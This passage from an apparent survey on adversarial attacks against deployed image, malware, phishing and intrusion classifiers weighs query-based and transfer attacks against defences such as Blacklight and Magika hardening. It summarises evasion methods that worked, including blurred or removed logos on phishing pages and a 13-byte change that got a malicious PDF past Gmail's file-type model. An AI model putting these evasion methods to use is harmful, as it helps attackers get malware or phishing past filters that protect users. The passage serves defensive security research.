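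Rate limits mostly affect long attacks. A 27,620-query attack takes about 15 minutes at 1,800 queries a minute, the most that Google's vision service allowed in 2019. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, the same attack takes eleven and a half days with one account, but a 218-query attack fits into one day. A daily limit on similar images would do more to stop short attacks, but the service would need the same similarity test as a history-based detector to enforce it, and would have the same false alarms.

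### False alarms at scale

Even at Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.2%, a service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly refuse 2,000 of them. It would refuse 9,000 at the 0.9% rate of Feng and colleagues' stricter setting, and 50,000 at the 5% rate of some early single-input detectors.

Attacks are probably rare, so many of the queries that a detector refuses will be legitimate. Suppose a detector wrongly refuses 2,000 queries a day. If ten attackers a day each send 218 queries and the detector catches them all, it also makes 2,180 correct refusals. With only one attacker a day, about nine out of ten refusals are wrong. A refusal is therefore weak evidence against a user, and staff who reviewed each one would spend most of their time on innocent people.

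False alarms may also grow faster than the traffic. A service with ten times as many users compares each query with up to ten times as many stored ones, so each query is more likely to match one by accident. If the number of queries and the chance of an accidental match both rose tenfold, false alarms would increase a hundredfold.

Many legitimate uses produce near-duplicates. Phones take several pictures in a burst, fixed cameras photograph the same scene all day, and shops photograph their products against the same background. People crop or compress a popular picture before reposting it, and software resends an image when a request times out. With a shared store, the service might answer only the first person who uploads a popular picture and refuse the rest.

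If a tenth of the million daily queries were video frames, most of Blacklight's false alarms would come from them. At the rate that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured, it would refuse about 31,700 frames, many times the number of other pictures it would refuse. QPA, which judges groups of queries, would refuse only 230 frames. A service could exempt trusted customers who send video, but then an attacker who took over one of their accounts would escape detection.

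### Tests on commercial services

Researchers have attacked commercial image services since at least 2018. Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as "dog", using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, twice the usual one.

Later attacks needed far fewer queries, mostly because they used surrogates. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reported that its surrogate-based attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, used 20 surrogates and a budget of 12 brightness levels, and reported success on 91% of 100 images on Google Cloud Vision with an average of 2.9 queries. *StyLess* (2023) succeeded on 85.2% of 1,000 images using one ResNet-50 as the surrogate and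 no feedback.

An attacker may not even need a surrogate. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) tested changes such as rotating an image, adding random noise and removing the colour. These fooled the services of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai almost every time and Amazon's about half the time. Most of these changes are easy to see, so the resulting images don't count as adversarial examples under a tight perturbation budget, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to get a picture past a filter. The attacks in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) likewise got past commercial detectors of pornography and violence with very few queries.

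Some of these success rates are less impressive than they look, because BASES and StyLess both counted an attack as successful if the service's top label changed. Google's service returns a list of overlapping labels, so a change from "dog" to "mammal" could count as a success even though the answer is still right. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack met a stricter standard.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran attacks directly on cloud services to check published claims of more than 95% success within 1,000 queries. They found the attacks less effective than claimed and blame common mistakes in earlier research. Their result suggests that query counts from laboratory models, including most of those in the defence literature, underestimate how many queries an attack needs against a commercial service. It doesn't contradict the results for transfer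 attacks, which hardly rely on queries.

Tests of defences on real services are rarer. *PuriDefense* (2024), which proposes a randomised form of purification, reports a test on Google Cloud Vision. Boundary Attack removed "dog" from the top five labels with an almost imperceptible change to the picture, but found no change that subtle when the defence was in place. The test used only one picture, so it is weak evidence of how well the defence works in general.

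### What companies deploy and what attackers do

Companies publish little about their filters, and it isn't publicly known whether any large service uses a detector like Blacklight or alters its scores to mislead attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial exception in its case study of Facebook's spam detection. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that work at scale, such as those that send many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and doesn't come immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which upload caused a penalty or which layer flagged it. The attacks in this literature, by contrast, rely on a prompt answer from a single model.

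The same group looked for real attackers who use adversarial examples. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the others that the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

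In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) report that of 100 of the pages that got past this detector, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 13 had no logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) confirms that removing the logo defeats detectors that rely on it. Other phishers leave the images unchanged. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) examined 13,000 pages and found that they evaded detection by methods such as using reputable hosting services or hiding the harmful content until a person clicked on something.

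Phishing pages also have to fool people. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with 470 participants, people recognised real phishing pages that had evaded the detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also altered pages in four ways themselves. Three of these kinds of alteration were about as deceptive as unaltered pages, and only added typing errors stood out. Participants often overlooked a replaced background but noticed misspelt words, so a small perturbation budget is a poor guide to what works on users.

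Query counts also leave out the attacker's work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on what they knew about phishing and web pages. An attacker whose time is valuable might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, since the extra 288 queries would cost about 43 cents. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 3 of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences gave any cost in money, and none included human effort.

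This evidence doesn't prove that real attackers never use query attacks, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge. A successful attack on an upload filter leaves a series of blocked uploads and one accepted picture, and the company might never connect them or make the attack public. Attackers may also turn to query attacks if the simple tricks stop working. For now, though, a company that spends its whole security budget on stopping query attacks is probably not defending against the attackers it faces.

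*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that each of the six most-studied types of attack could apply to real uses of AI. But researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available in practice.

### Malware: few places to change, no need to be subtle

Adversarial training stops most transfer attacks built on ordinary surrogates. These attacks escape most other defences because they need no feedback. But adversarial training isn't common practice in every field, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without it.

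Gmail first checks attachments for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Google had published the same version of the network that Gmail used, so the researchers could compute the attack on their own copy without querying Gmail.

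An attacker can't change a malicious file as freely as a photograph. The file must still open and do its harm, so the opening bytes that identify its type must stay the same, and many formats contain lengths or checksums that must remain correct. But most formats have comments, names or unused fields that the attacker can fill with anything. Nasr and colleagues could usually free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. They fooled Magika on 90% of files across seven common formats by changing only 13 bytes in such places.

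They then emailed one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a PDF that popular virus scanners missed, and had removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail seemed to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The recipient's computer therefore had to recognise the file without the ending, as one running Ubuntu Linux did. The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

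Retraining the network and keeping the new version secret helped only a little. With ten changed bytes, an attack built on one surrogate model still succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the exact model. Attackers who trained several surrogates came close to the original success rate. Nasr and colleagues developed a stronger defence, which limited a well-equipped attacker to 20% success with 50 changed bytes. Google has deployed it in Gmail.

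This is a rare example of a published defence in a major service, but the 50-byte limit means less than a perturbation budget does for images. Nobody looks at the bytes in a comment field, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 50 if the format has room for 1,000. The test also covered only transfer attacks. An attacker can email files to a private account and check which ones arrive, which is effectively a label-only query. Nasr and colleagues name query attacks as one of the two strategies still open to an attacker who doesn't have the model. Their stated aim was to make Magika strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, rather than fully robust.

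### Network intrusion: attackers who can barely ask

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack. It typically judges each connection by features such as its duration, number of packets and total bytes. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, explain why an attacker can't adjust these features one at a time, as they could with pixels. Suppose a connection sends 10 packets totalling 5,000 bytes. If the attacker adds a packet of 1,600 bytes, the total rises to 6,600 bytes and the average packet size from 500 to 600, and the connection probably lasts longer. Other features, such as the protocol, can take only certain values, and a wrong one may break the connection.

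Attackers also get little feedback, because the detector reports only to the network's owner. They can observe only whether a connection still works or how quickly the system responds, and frequent probing can itself set off an alarm. Ennaji and colleagues still think attacks using these indirect signals are realistic. They propose slightly altering the traffic features that an attacker seems to be exploring, to make the signals misleading. As with noise added to images, a patient attacker might be able to average these changes away.

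*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) doubts that the threat is practical at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees about attacks that use gradients, because outsiders have no access to the model and the detectors aren't built to answer their queries. It considers simple blind changes, which need neither a model nor query responses, the most practical way to evade detection. A defence against query attacks would not stop these changes.
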